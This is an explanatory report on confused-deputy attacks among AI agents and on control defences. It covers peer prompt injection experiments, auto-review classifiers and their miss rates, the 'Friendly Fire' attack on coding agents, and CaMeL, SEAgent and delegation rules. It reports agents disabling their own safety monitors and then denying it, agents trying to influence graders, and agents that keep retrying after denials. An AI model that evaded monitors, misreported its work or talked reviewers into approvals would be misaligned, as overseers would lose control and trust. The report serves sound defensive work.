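Models should become more suspicious of a stranger's instructions as they get better at following the October 2026 Model Spec, which lists manipulation by third parties as a separate source of risk. The earlier list, as Mowshowitz reports it, had only a general entry for harmful instructions. Models may be less suspicious of a colleague's instructions, because developers want their agents to work in teams and a sub-agent that questioned every assignment would be of little use.

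Much newer models still sometimes obeyed other agents in the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, where such agents' requests played a part in up to a quarter of the decisions to join the attack.

The sample contained only agents that had joined, leaving out any that received an assignment and ignored it, so it doesn't establish a compliance rate of 25%. The actual rate could be much lower or much higher, and a customer's agent, running with the usual safeguards, might well behave differently.

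A high rate of compliance also would not show by itself that the peer effect persists, because a model might obey peers and users equally. That would indicate a general problem with harmful requests. To find out whether the effect has shrunk, researchers would have to give a current model the same words and the same tools, and vary only whether the harness labels the sender as a peer or a user.

### From experiments to deployed systems

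On a reach graph, an edge to a language model works only some of the time. There are several reasons not to use one of these scores as the probability that it works.

Lupinacci and colleagues told the receiving model that other agents would call on it to complete specific operations, but set no limits on those operations beyond the general instruction to be secure. Carrying out a peer's command was therefore close to what the model had been told to do. A deployed agent may have a much narrower role, such as answering questions about invoices, which would make a request to install software look out of place. The set-up is artificial but not far-fetched, since plenty of coding agents do have broad roles and a tool that runs commands.

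The tool also made a large difference. Three models went from complete failure with some tools to complete success with another, even though the peer had the same authority each time. In a real system, the permissions behind the tool also limit the damage. But one narrow tool can be enough to do harm, as the lock agent needed only one to open the front door in the household example from the start.

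Neither experiment tested whether a model could tell a legitimate request from an illegitimate one of the same kind. Let $a$ be the share of authorized requests that an agent carries out, and $u$ the share of unauthorized ones. Lupinacci and colleagues measured only $u$. Suppose two agents both have $u = 0.2$, but one has $a = 0.95$ and the other $a = 0.3$. The first is fairly good at telling authorized requests from unauthorized ones, while the second refuses most requests of either kind. They would get the same score in the experiment, though only the first would be worth deploying.

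When the two kinds of request are identical and the model gets no other information about the sender, $a$ and $u$ must be equal, however good the model is.

### Obeying a peer or failing to recognise harm?

A model can comply with a harmful request because it defers to whoever is asking, or because it doesn't notice the harm. Success rates don't distinguish between these two failures, which need different fixes. A model that defers needs to learn that peers have limited authority, while one that misses the harm needs to get better at reading commands and would have the same problem with a human user.

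For direct requests, Lupinacci and colleagues recorded whether the model identified the command as malicious. The model ran the command in about 80 of the 108 model–prompt pairs. It had recognised the command as malicious in 11 of these, and gave no sign of having noticed in the other 69 or so. At least for direct requests, failing to recognise harm was therefore a more common problem than recognising it and complying anyway.

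For the peer route, the researchers recorded whether the system still produced its normal output, but not whether the receiving model recognised the threat. The paper's central claim, that models apply laxer standards to other agents, therefore lacks its most direct test. It would be good evidence of deference if cautious models had recognised the command as malicious and run it because a peer had asked. But if they had failed to notice the threat without the suspicious wording, the sender might have been irrelevant.

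Many of the requests that matter for AI control, such as opening a door or publishing a release, contain nothing recognisably harmful. Models could easily obey these requests more often than they obeyed requests to install hostile software, because ordinary requests lack the warning signs that made some models refuse.

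## What changes when the trusted AI is a reviewer?

Operators can have a second model check an agent's actions before they run. This reviewer reads what the agent has done and what it proposes to do next, then approves or blocks the proposed action. That puts the reviewer in much the same position as the lock agent. Its input is an interface, since the agent under review produced much of what it reads. The reviewer also has authority, even if it holds no permissions itself, because its approval makes the harness carry out actions that the harness would otherwise refuse.

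Coding agents already use such reviewers on a large scale. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox and has to ask before it does anything outside. Since April 2026, users have been able to send these requests to a reviewer called auto-review instead of answering them personally. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven, and Codex had to stop and ask the user three times.

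Anthropic's Claude Code has a similar feature, auto mode, whose reviewer Anthropic calls a classifier. By November 2026, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions started in auto mode by default on every plan.

OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the feature as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The agent's settings do stay the same, but it now needs a model's approval, rather than a person's, to act outside the sandbox. On a reach graph, anything the reviewer can approve is within the agent's reach whenever the agent can get the reviewer to approve it.

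### Wrong verdicts and misused tools

A reviewer can approve something it should have blocked. If it also has tools, the text it reads may lead it to misuse them, which is the ordinary confused deputy problem.

Developers can rule out tool misuse by giving the reviewer no tools. If the surrounding software accepts only "approve" or "block" from the reviewer, a hostile input can at worst cause the wrong verdict. This limit doesn't depend on how badly the input misleads the reviewer, so it will still hold when agents become more persuasive.

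Nothing comparable can guarantee a correct verdict, because the verdict has to depend on what the reviewer reads, and an authorized request can look exactly like an unauthorized one. Better models and information make mistakes rarer. Developers can also limit the harm from a mistake by keeping some decisions away from the reviewer. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that Claude Code's users can write deny rules, which block an action in every mode, regardless of what the classifier would have decided.

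### A reviewer that runs what it inspects

In July 2026, the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, published a demonstration called "Friendly Fire". Its researchers asked Claude Code and Codex to check an outside software library for security problems, with auto mode and auto-review switched on. The library contained material meant to mislead the agents, and they ran a hostile program that came with it. Because the agents could run programs as well as review the library, its author gained the use of their permissions.

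The researchers say that they repeated this many times with several models, but they give no success rate. They told both companies, although neither company's disclosure policy covers such attacks. They recommend that no agent read untrusted data while it can run arbitrary code or reach security-critical systems.

They also doubt that AI should be used for cyber defence at all until someone deals with these risks. Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI disagrees in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*. He blames the common practice of combining untrusted data, command execution and sensitive environments in one process. Both positions lead to much the same design for a reviewer, which separates reading from the power to act.

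That separation can make the reviewer less accurate. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) found that a code reviewer with access to the whole repository and the ability to run code caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms than one that saw only the proposed change. As a reasonable compromise, ordinary software could run the tests in a disposable sandbox without credentials and pass the results to the reviewer. Codex's auto-review can make read-only checks, though it seldom does. Even these can expose the reviewer to more text that the agent wrote.

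### Evidence the agent cannot edit

If a reviewer relied on the agent's summary of its work, a scheming agent could leave out the part that mattered. The harness should therefore record the agent's actions itself.

Claude Code goes further and removes the agent's prose before the classifier reads the record. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent could otherwise talk the classifier into a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user had already approved the action. Claude Code also removes the results of tool calls, because planted instructions usually arrive in them. The classifier then sees mainly the user's messages and the tool calls.

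The filter prevents the classifier from checking some facts. If the agent cancels a job by its number, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found that number in a search or invented it. Even so, the classifier did worse on Anthropic's tests when it could read the agent's prose and tool results. It missed the fewest dangerous actions when it saw only the tool calls, but then it also blocked actions that users had clearly asked for. Codex's reviewer receives the agent's visible messages and tool results, which give it more evidence but could also mislead it.

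Delegation makes user messages less reliable as evidence of what the user authorized. A sub-agent receives the orchestrator's assignment as a user message, so every task looks authorized. Claude Code's classifier therefore checks the assignment before the sub-agent starts, while it can still tell that an agent chose the task. When the sub-agent finishes, the classifier also reviews its full history of actions. If it finds a problem then, the orchestrator still gets the results, with a warning attached.

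The records and monitors also need protection from the agent. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) describes two cases from that October. One agent, which had been told not to send messages on the workplace chat app, switched off security alerts while repairing a testing system. Three days later, another removed its monitor while copying code from a different project, then told the programmer it had not. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revises Agent Review as Researcher Flags Oversight Risk* (2026) reports that neither run stopped automatically and that OpenAI has since revised a review check.

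OpenAI has not established whether these agents were overzealous or inclined to evade monitoring. The fix is the same either way, because an agent that can edit its monitor's settings can disable the monitor by accident or on purpose. METR and Redwood Research, investigating the July incident, found that models have also tried to influence automated graders. However, OpenAI says that none of the log tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors read.

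By default, Claude Code's classifier blocks the agent from writing to its own session transcripts. This helps, but the classifier uses those transcripts as evidence for later verdicts, so a missed attempt to change them could corrupt those verdicts too. Keeping the transcripts somewhere the agent has no permission to write would be safer.

### Who can issue a verdict, and in what form

The classifier in Claude Code first answers with a single token, yes or no. It looks at the action again and reasons before deciding only if that first answer is to block.

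The reviewer's explanation is another output, and it usually goes back to the agent. Codex passes on the reviewer's reasons, and Trębacz and colleagues report that the agent then found an acceptable alternative in more than half of cases. In most Claude Code sessions, the agent now gets only a fixed message that the classifier blocked the action. This limits what a scheming agent can learn about what the reviewer noticed, at the expense of some guidance for an honest agent.

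The approval has to come from an identity that the agent cannot use. In Google's repository, the agent account's token was enough to fabricate a review history. By default, Claude Code's classifier blocks Claude from approving its own pull requests and from merging one that no human has approved. It also blocks comments that act as commands to automated systems, the kind that opened Google's gate.

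An approval should also cover only the action somebody considered. When a user overrules a denial in Codex, the approval applies to one retry of that exact action, and the reviewer can still refuse the retry.

A reviewer with a separate identity doesn't necessarily judge independently. OpenAI's code reviewer used the same underlying model as the agent that wrote the code. Trębacz and colleagues watch for signs that the model has learned to get around its own checks. They had found none by December 2025, but they have no direct way to measure this. If operators suspect a model of scheming, a second copy of it is also untrusted. An older, weaker model may be easier to trust, but OpenAI's tests found that more powerful models were better at recognising both risks and the user's intentions. Operators may therefore have to choose between a reviewer they trust more and one that makes fewer mistakes.

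### How often is the verdict wrong?

The companies have published several miss rates, meaning the share of dangerous actions that the reviewer let through. The figures for August come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). One of the tests behind those figures used attacks that Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, had inserted into records of real coding sessions.

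| Reviewer | Test | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, April 2026 | Synthetic cases of an agent exceeding its task | 9.7% |
| Codex, April 2026 | Synthetic prompt injections, three types of attack | 0.7% |
| Claude Code, March 2026 | 52 real cases of an agent exceeding its task | 17% |
| Claude Code, March 2026 | 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 5.7% |
| Claude Code, August 2026 | Dangerous commands from a study of human reviewers | 11% |
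| Claude Code, August 2026 | Apollo's attacks, after improvements | 7% |

The tests differ too much to compare the products. The only figure from real misconduct is also the worst, but it is based on just 52 cases, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 8% to 30%. Apollo's attacks succeeded 12% of the time before Anthropic improved the classifier, and some of the improvement was on attacks Anthropic had never seen. So the error rate can be reduced, but it was still well above zero after the improvement.

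In most of the 17% that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but treated something the user had said as permission for an action the statement didn't cover. For example, a request to clean up a pull request does not authorize the agent to overwrite the code's history. This is an authorization failure, since the classifier had also identified the user correctly. Lupinacci and colleagues found a different problem with direct requests, where models mostly gave no sign of having noticed the harm.

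Anthropic also commissioned a comparison from the company Trajectory Labs, which tried 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. No attempt succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but attacks on Claude models with no reviewer succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so the classifier had almost no successful attacks to prevent. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the success rate fell from 19.03% with full access to 5.83% with auto-review. Some of this drop of about 70% may be due to the sandbox.

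For AI control, that reduction is more informative than Claude's perfect score. A model's resistance to other people's instructions does not protect the operators if the model itself is the attacker. They then depend on the reviewer and the sandbox.

### Failed reviews, repeated attempts and people

If the reviewer returns no usable verdict, Claude Code denies the action, so a fault in the reviewer doesn't count as approval. The exception is the final review of a sub-agent's work. If another safety system refuses that review request, the orchestrator still receives the results, with a warning that they are unreviewed, and has to decide how much to trust them.

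An agent may also keep trying after the reviewer denies a request. Codex interrupts the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. If each attempt had an independent 7% chance of getting past the reviewer, the chance of at least one success would be $1 - 0.93^3 \approx 0.20$ in three attempts and $1 - 0.93^{20} \approx 0.77$ in twenty. Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, but limiting them still matters.

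The limit is weaker when nobody is there to ask. In March 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Code would end an unattended run that reached the limit. According to its later documentation, the blocked action doesn't run, but Claude keeps working. The change is more convenient for long tasks but seems less safe if the agent might be scheming.

Escalation to a person helps only if the person is paying attention. In the human study, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, and auto mode caught 89%. The testers caught about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. The gap between the testers and auto mode is very large, though the testers might take more care with their own projects, and Anthropic was testing a feature it wanted to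 make the default.

This is a good reason to ask people rarely, and about things worth their attention. Claude Code's users reject only 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans Claude proposes. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

### Would auto-review have stopped the July attack?

OpenAI ran auto-review on records of agents involved in the attack on Hugging Face. In preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI tested.

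The agents were not acting under this reviewer, so the result shows what it would have flagged, but not how the agents would have responded. They might have stopped after a few denials or, given how persistent they were, kept looking for actions the reviewer would approve. OpenAI doesn't report the number of runs or the false alarm rate. The reviewer also flagged only "most" of the dangerous actions, and in July a single success could help hundreds of other agents because they shared credentials and methods.

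The July agents were also fairly easy to notice. Trębacz and colleagues warn that auto-review does not protect against scheming, because a model that hides its intentions can make a harmful request look harmless or do its damage inside the sandbox, which auto-review doesn't check. Anthropic says it tuned its classifier to catch overeager agents and honest mistakes because those were the failures it had examples of. Both companies also recommend monitoring the model's reasoning, which might reveal a bad intention behind an action that looks fine.

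## Which defences limit the threat, and what do they leave open?

A reviewer model can misjudge a request, and so can the privileged model that receives it. Defences enforced by ordinary software are the most reliable, because they don't depend on a model's judgement.

### Separate identities, short-lived credentials and isolation

The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors recommend giving each agent its own identity and cryptographic keys. Operators should keep a registry of known agents and refuse any agent or key that isn't in it. This would have helped in Google's repository, where an agent posted from an account with collaborator status, and at OpenAI, where many workloads shared one credential. An identity doesn't by itself restrict what an agent can do, but most other checks depend on it.

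Signatures can show which agent changed a record and reveal later tampering. Google's guide *Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit* (Saboo and Dong, 2026) describes a customer support agent that issues refunds. The agent signs every change it makes to the database with a key that never leaves secure hardware, and a guard checks the signature before the database accepts the change. If someone later alters a refund directly in the database, the signature no longer matches and an audit will find the problem. But a misled agent can still sign an improper refund, so something else has to decide whether the refund was allowed.

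Saboo and Dong leave that decision to a gateway, a program that applies fixed rules outside the model. They explain that a refund limit in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) is not a security boundary, because planted text can override it and a model update can change how well it works. A gateway can refuse any refund above the value of the order, whatever the model concludes. The rule in their demonstration only looks for the price of one order, so a real system would have to look up the value of each order. Their gateway also searches for phrases typical of prompt injection, but this would do little to stop an ordinary, polite request from another agent.

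Short-lived credentials mainly protect against theft. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends credentials that expire when a job ends, and newly issued ones for each high-impact action, so a stolen token is useful only briefly. These measures do less against a confused deputy, which is entitled to request new credentials and will do so for the improper action too. To prevent that, the service that issues credentials would need to identify whose request the deputy is carrying out.

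Isolation removes edges from the reach graph. Saboo and Dong run all agent-written code in a sandbox with no network access, little memory and a five-second time limit. The Australian Signals Directorate advises operators to separate high-risk agents from the rest and prevent them from writing to logs. Isolation is probably the best of these measures against an untrusted model, provided no shared service reconnects what the operators separated, as one did at OpenAI. However, isolated agents can't work together.

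### A rule for delegation

Agents that do work together have to pass requests to each other. A simple rule limits what those requests can achieve: a relayed request may use only the permissions that every party in the chain holds. If the chain runs from $c_0$, which made the request, to $c_n$, which carries it out, the available permissions are

$$E = P(c_0) \cap P(c_1) \cap \dots \cap P(c_n)$$

$E$ can contain only what is in $P(c_0)$, so no component gains a permission by asking another to act, and each component's reach shrinks to its own permissions.

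In the earlier example, the triage agent is allowed to read bug reports and comment on them. The repair agent is also allowed to edit code and open pull requests. When the repair agent acts on the triage agent's request, it can only read and comment on bug reports, because those are the only permissions they share. The release tool is only allowed to publish, so it shares no permission with either agent and must refuse requests from both.

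| Component | Own permissions | Reach without the rule | Reach under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage agent | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Repair agent | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Release tool | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The delegation rule is stricter than checking only the original requester's rights. Suppose a maintainer with full access asks the triage agent to summarise new bug reports, but the triage agent instead asks the repair agent to change some code. Checking only the maintainer's rights would allow the change, but the delegation rule would prevent it because the triage agent is also in the chain and can't edit code.

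The rule also brings the team's useful work to a halt. The repair agent can no longer fix a bug that the triage agent reports, and the release tool can no longer publish the repair agent's finished work. To restore some of this, someone who holds a permission has to lend it explicitly. Let $G_i(t)$ be the permissions that others have granted to party $c_i$ for task $t$. The rule then becomes

$$E(t) = \bigcap_{i=0}^{n} \left( P(c_i) \cup G_i(t) \right)$$

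For example, a maintainer could let the triage agent request code edits and a pull request, but only for one bug and only until the end of the day. The agent's reach would temporarily grow from two permissions to four, but it still couldn't get anything published. Grants also explain why the password program is harmless. Its users can't write to the password file, but the operators have granted each of them one narrow use of it.

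The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance is similar to this rule but less strict. It advises that agents should not be able to change their own privileges, and that they should be able to delegate without approval only if the delegation has an expiry time and a recorded chain of grants.

Deciding which permissions to grant is the hard part. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), ask how to give an agent only the permissions it needs when its actions aren't fully predictable. An agent with too few permissions will keep stopping to ask for more, but generous grants restore the access that the rule removed.

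### Who belongs in the chain?

The rule works only if the software can identify who is in the chain. The harness can record each sender where the models can't edit the record, but the common protocols don't yet carry a full chain between systems. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that identifying agents came up repeatedly at a recent meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. She adds that much of the discussion was about old problems, including delegation.

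A complete record of senders can still omit the author of text that an agent reads and acts on. When Costello tested ServiceNow's agents, an administrator made the request, but text that another user had planted in a ticket determined what the agents did. The rule would have allowed the agents to copy the confidential ticket if the chain listed only the administrator and the agents. Adding the author of the planted text to the chain would have blocked the copying, because that user had no right to read the confidential ticket.

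The safest rule is to allow an agent only those actions that everyone whose text it has read is permitted to take. Under this rule, once a repair agent opens a stranger's bug report, it can do only what that stranger could do until its task ends. Most useful agents read text from people with few permissions, so operators would soon turn the rule off. A system that tracks which text influenced which action can instead restrict each action according to the permissions of the people whose text influenced it.

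### CaMeL separates the plan from the data

Debenedetti and colleagues developed one such system, CaMeL, in 2025. It uses two language models. A privileged model receives the user's request and plans which tools to call and in what order. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads emails, web pages and other untrusted text and extracts the values that the plan needs. Ordinary software then runs the plan. It tracks where each value came from and checks that origin against a policy before a tool can use the value.

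An instruction hidden in an email therefore can't add a step to the plan. If a user asks for a web search, the plan contains no call to the front door's lock, and nothing in the search results can add one. This protects against the ordinary form of prompt injection, whether or not the quarantined model recognises the attack.

CaMeL protects the steps it plans better than the values used in them. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, which presents a competing system, describes a test in which a homeowner asks CaMeL to give their daughter access to the front door, using an ID from a recent message. An attacker has added text to that message, and the quarantined model returns the attacker's ID instead. CaMeL carries out the steps as planned and gives the wrong person access. Tracking the source of the ID doesn't obviously help, because the correct ID would have come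 from the same message. A policy could refuse every ID that comes from a message, but it would also block the homeowner's legitimate request.

This also makes CaMeL less useful in general. The privileged model must plan before any model has read the data, so CaMeL handles tasks poorly when their steps depend on that data. For example, an assistant can't plan how to carry out the requests in a manager's email before reading it.

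How well CaMeL protects against an untrusted model depends on which of the two roles that model has. If it is the quarantined model, it can return false values but can't call tools or change the plan. The separation offers little protection if the untrusted model is the privileged one, because that model writes the plan. Operators would probably want their most capable model to do the planning, and that may well be the model they trust least.

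### Mandatory access control

Under mandatory access control, an administrator sets rules that ordinary users and programs can't override. The competing system, SEAgent, applies this idea to groups of agents. It works in four steps:

1. Before the agents start, someone labels every agent, tool and database. An agent is either trusted or "unfiltered", meaning that nobody has verified it. A tool's labels include how sensitive its action is and whether its results are private or unverified.
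2. As the agents work, SEAgent draws a graph of which user, agent, tool or database passed information to which.
3. Before each tool call, SEAgent compares the paths in the graph with its policies, starting with the most specific. The first policy that matches determines whether to allow the call, block it or ask the user. If no policy matches, the call goes ahead.
4. After each round, SEAgent clears the graph and the agents' working memory. A separate model picks out earlier material that the next request needs, and SEAgent restores the connections that go with it.

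One SEAgent policy covers the confused deputy by blocking any path from an unfiltered agent to a tool of more than low sensitivity, however many other agents lie in between. In the household example, the search agent is unfiltered and the unlocking tool is highly sensitive, so SEAgent blocks the call even though the lock agent making it is trusted.

SEAgent reduced the success rate of attacks to 0% on InjecAgent and AgentDojo, two benchmarks of planted instructions. On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 39.14% of the time against an agent with no defence. The researchers had no large benchmark for confused deputies, so the evidence on those attacks is a single case study, the smart lock.

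The effect on usefulness is less clear. The researchers measured it on another benchmark, API-Bank, where the share of correct tool calls fell from 72.97% to 68.29% on average, which they call a modest difference. For tasks that needed two tools, however, it fell from 74.39% to 50.00%, a loss too large to call modest. It rose slightly for tasks that needed one tool, and from 66.67% to 77.78% for tasks that needed three or more. This uneven pattern may be partly noise.

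Those figures come from single agents. The researchers also ran travel and mortgage tasks with up to nine agents, and SEAgent completed at least as many as the unprotected system. But they left out the labels and policies because the tools were simulated, so this test can't show how many legitimate requests between agents the confused deputy policy would block, which is the drawback that matters most here. In a software team, that policy would presumably stop an unfiltered triage agent from starting any repair, much as the delegation rule does without grants.

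SEAgent also depends on its labels. In another version of the API-Bank test, it blocked two legitimate tasks because the agent had consulted Wikipedia, which the researchers had labelled unfiltered. They suggest labelling Wikipedia trusted in a real deployment. That would prevent these false alarms, but anyone can edit Wikipedia, so text planted there would also be treated as trusted.

The researchers assume that agents exceed their authority only when an outsider's text leads them to. The confused deputy policy doesn't need this assumption, because it checks the path of a request rather than the reason for it. But SEAgent's "trusted" label is for agents from a verified source, so an operator's own model would qualify even if the operator suspected it of scheming. Anyone using SEAgent for AI control would have to label that model "unfiltered".

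### Scoring messages by a model's attention

Other defences try to judge the messages themselves. He, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *To trust or not to trust*, score each message by looking inside a language model while it reads. The model's attention weights describe how strongly each piece of text affects what it is processing. A model has many attention heads, each with its own weights. He and colleagues took the weight $\alpha_i$ that a head gives to each of the $|M|$ tokens (word fragments) in a message $M$ and calculated their geometric mean:

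$$\mathrm{Attn}(M) = \left( \prod_{i=1}^{|M|} \alpha_i \right)^{1/|M|}$$

They averaged this over the model's layers to get one number per head. They then trained six simple statistical classifiers on these numbers to recognise messages that were inaccurate, illogical, irrelevant, biased, unclear or badly written. The system drops a message if any of the six scores is too high.

The method still worked when most of the agents were malicious. With three of four agents compromised, it caught 75–84% of the malicious messages, depending on the attack and the type of question. It also flagged about 15% of messages where it should have flagged none. One attack meant to make the group refuse its task succeeded on physics questions 97% of the time without the defence and 28% with it, although the paper's text gives the second figure as below 25%.

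False alarms would be a problem in normal use, when malicious messages are rare. With one compromised agent or none, the method flagged 7–10% of innocent messages. Suppose one message in 100 is malicious, and the method catches 80% of those and flags 8% of the rest. Out of 10,000 messages, it would catch 80 malicious ones and drop 792 innocent ones, or about ten innocent messages for each malicious one caught.

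More fundamentally, none of the six scores measures whether the sender is authorised to make a request. A message asking the lock agent to open the front door can be accurate, logical, relevant, unbiased, clear and well written. The attacks in the experiments mostly introduced errors or refusals, which the scores were built to detect, so the results are poor evidence of how well the scores would catch requests that are wrong only because of who is making them.

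He and colleagues also keep a record for each agent and remove any agent that has more than 80% of its messages flagged over its last 20 queries. In their tests, this removed every malicious agent and no innocent ones. An untrusted model that made only one improper request in 20 messages would stay far below that threshold. He and colleagues discuss attackers who know about the defence but don't test any. They argue that such attackers couldn't access the scores to practise against them, but this is less reassuring when the attacker is already inside the system and can see which of its messages get a reply.

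The scoring model was Llama 3.1 8B, and the strongest agents it judged ran on GPT-4o. Both models are several generations old. Newer models might produce clearer signals or write harmful messages that look more normal, and these results don't show which.

### Human approval

A human reviewer can ask questions that fixed rules don't cover, such as why a bug report should lead to a release. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends human approval before any action where a mistake would have serious consequences, including resetting systems, connecting out of the network and deleting critical records. Designers or operators should decide which actions need approval, because an agent could decide that none do.

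Human approval becomes less effective as people get used to giving it. In Anthropic's study, testers caught a much smaller share of dangerous commands after dozens of requests than at the start of a session. Adding an approval step for every new risk could therefore make operators less safe.

When SEAgent asks the user about a tool call, one option is to always allow calls that match the same pattern. Choosing it creates a new policy that takes priority over the existing ones. A tired user who clicks it to dismiss a warning changes the access rules for every later request of that kind, so the decision should at least expire.

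An attentive person can still approve the wrong thing if the record is misleading. Lisichkin made a malicious change in his copy of Google's repository look as if it had passed review. The harness should therefore produce the approval screen itself instead of relying on an agent's summary, and the screen should show the exact action and everyone whose request or text led to it. SEAgent does part of this by showing the path through the agents and a short explanation of the risk.

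The delegation rule treats an approval as a grant of permission, so the person who gives it should hold that permission, and the approval should cover one action. The Australian Signals Directorate suggests that several agents approve moderate-risk actions and that a human also approve high-risk ones. This may help against random mistakes, but it protects much less if the agents run on the same model, because a request that misleads one will probably mislead the others.

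### What is binding and what is advice?

Almost everything that governments have published on this threat is advice. On 1 May, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) announced guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate published jointly with the US National Security Agency and agencies from Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The guidance creates no legal duties, and its most restrictive recommendation is to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive. Many organisations already ignore this, since coding agents routinely work on valuable software.

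NIST's work on agent identity is at an earlier stage. The February draft by Booth and colleagues consists mostly of questions, including how to delegate authority and how to trace the sources of an agent's data. It also lists potentially useful existing standards, such as OAuth, a widely used system for issuing access tokens. NIST plans to produce a practice guide with worked examples. The work excludes agents from untrusted outside sources for now, though an organisation's own untrusted model seems to fall within its scope.

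The draft drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* by the conference organiser Identiverse. In mid-November, the responsible NIST centre's project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still described the project as potential and invited comments. Meanwhile, NIST staff have begun a series of blog posts on the subject. The second is Booth (2026), *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*.

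NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (October 2026) is the official document closest to AI control. It covers incidents in which agents take significant actions against their operators' controls without instructions from the operator or an attacker, whereas most other security guidance assumes an attacker. Its ten practices include securing the monitors themselves and checking containment before agents resume work, which OpenAI failed to do well enough in July. The practices are voluntary and aimed mainly at organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents.

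Breaking a "must" in a technical standard means only that a product doesn't conform to it. For example, a server that accepts tokens issued for another service doesn't conform to the Model Context Protocol, which forbids this. A customer can make any of this advice binding by writing it into a supplier's contract.

### What remains open

Every defence that doesn't rely on a model's judgement relies on software, which can have flaws. IsolateGPT, an earlier system, gives each tool its own isolated model, uses a central model to plan the work, and treats any tool call outside the plan as an attack. But it also starts extra models for intermediate steps, and the SEAgent researchers found that it didn't check those models' permissions properly. An attacker could plant text in a database that made one of them open a front door. Agents at OpenAI became administrators through a similar flaw in the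 package service. The program that enforces the delegation rule would be an equally attractive target, because a flaw there could restore every edge at once.

Someone also has to write the policies. With 20 agents and 80 tools, they must decide about 1,600 agent-tool pairs, even before considering who may ask for what. Labelling each agent and tool instead takes only 100 decisions, which is why systems like SEAgent use labels, but a tool's label applies to all its uses. A language model proposed SEAgent's labels and people corrected them, so any mistake they missed can still get into the rules. SEAgent's developers don't claim that its policies are complete. The system allows any call that no policy matches, including harmful calls the policy writers didn't anticipate. Blocking unmatched calls by default would be safer, but it would interrupt legitimate work whenever the policies missed a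 case.

The largest gap is requests that are permitted but harmful. A refund within the order's value passes Google's gateway even if the customer never returned anything. An orchestrator with the right to publish may release broken software because it relies on a sub-agent's false report. An untrusted model that is allowed to edit code doesn't need a deputy to introduce a subtle flaw, and each party that passes the change along may hold every permission the rule requires. Access control would allow all of these actions, so catching the harm requires a model or a person to examine the work itself, which means relying on their judgement again.
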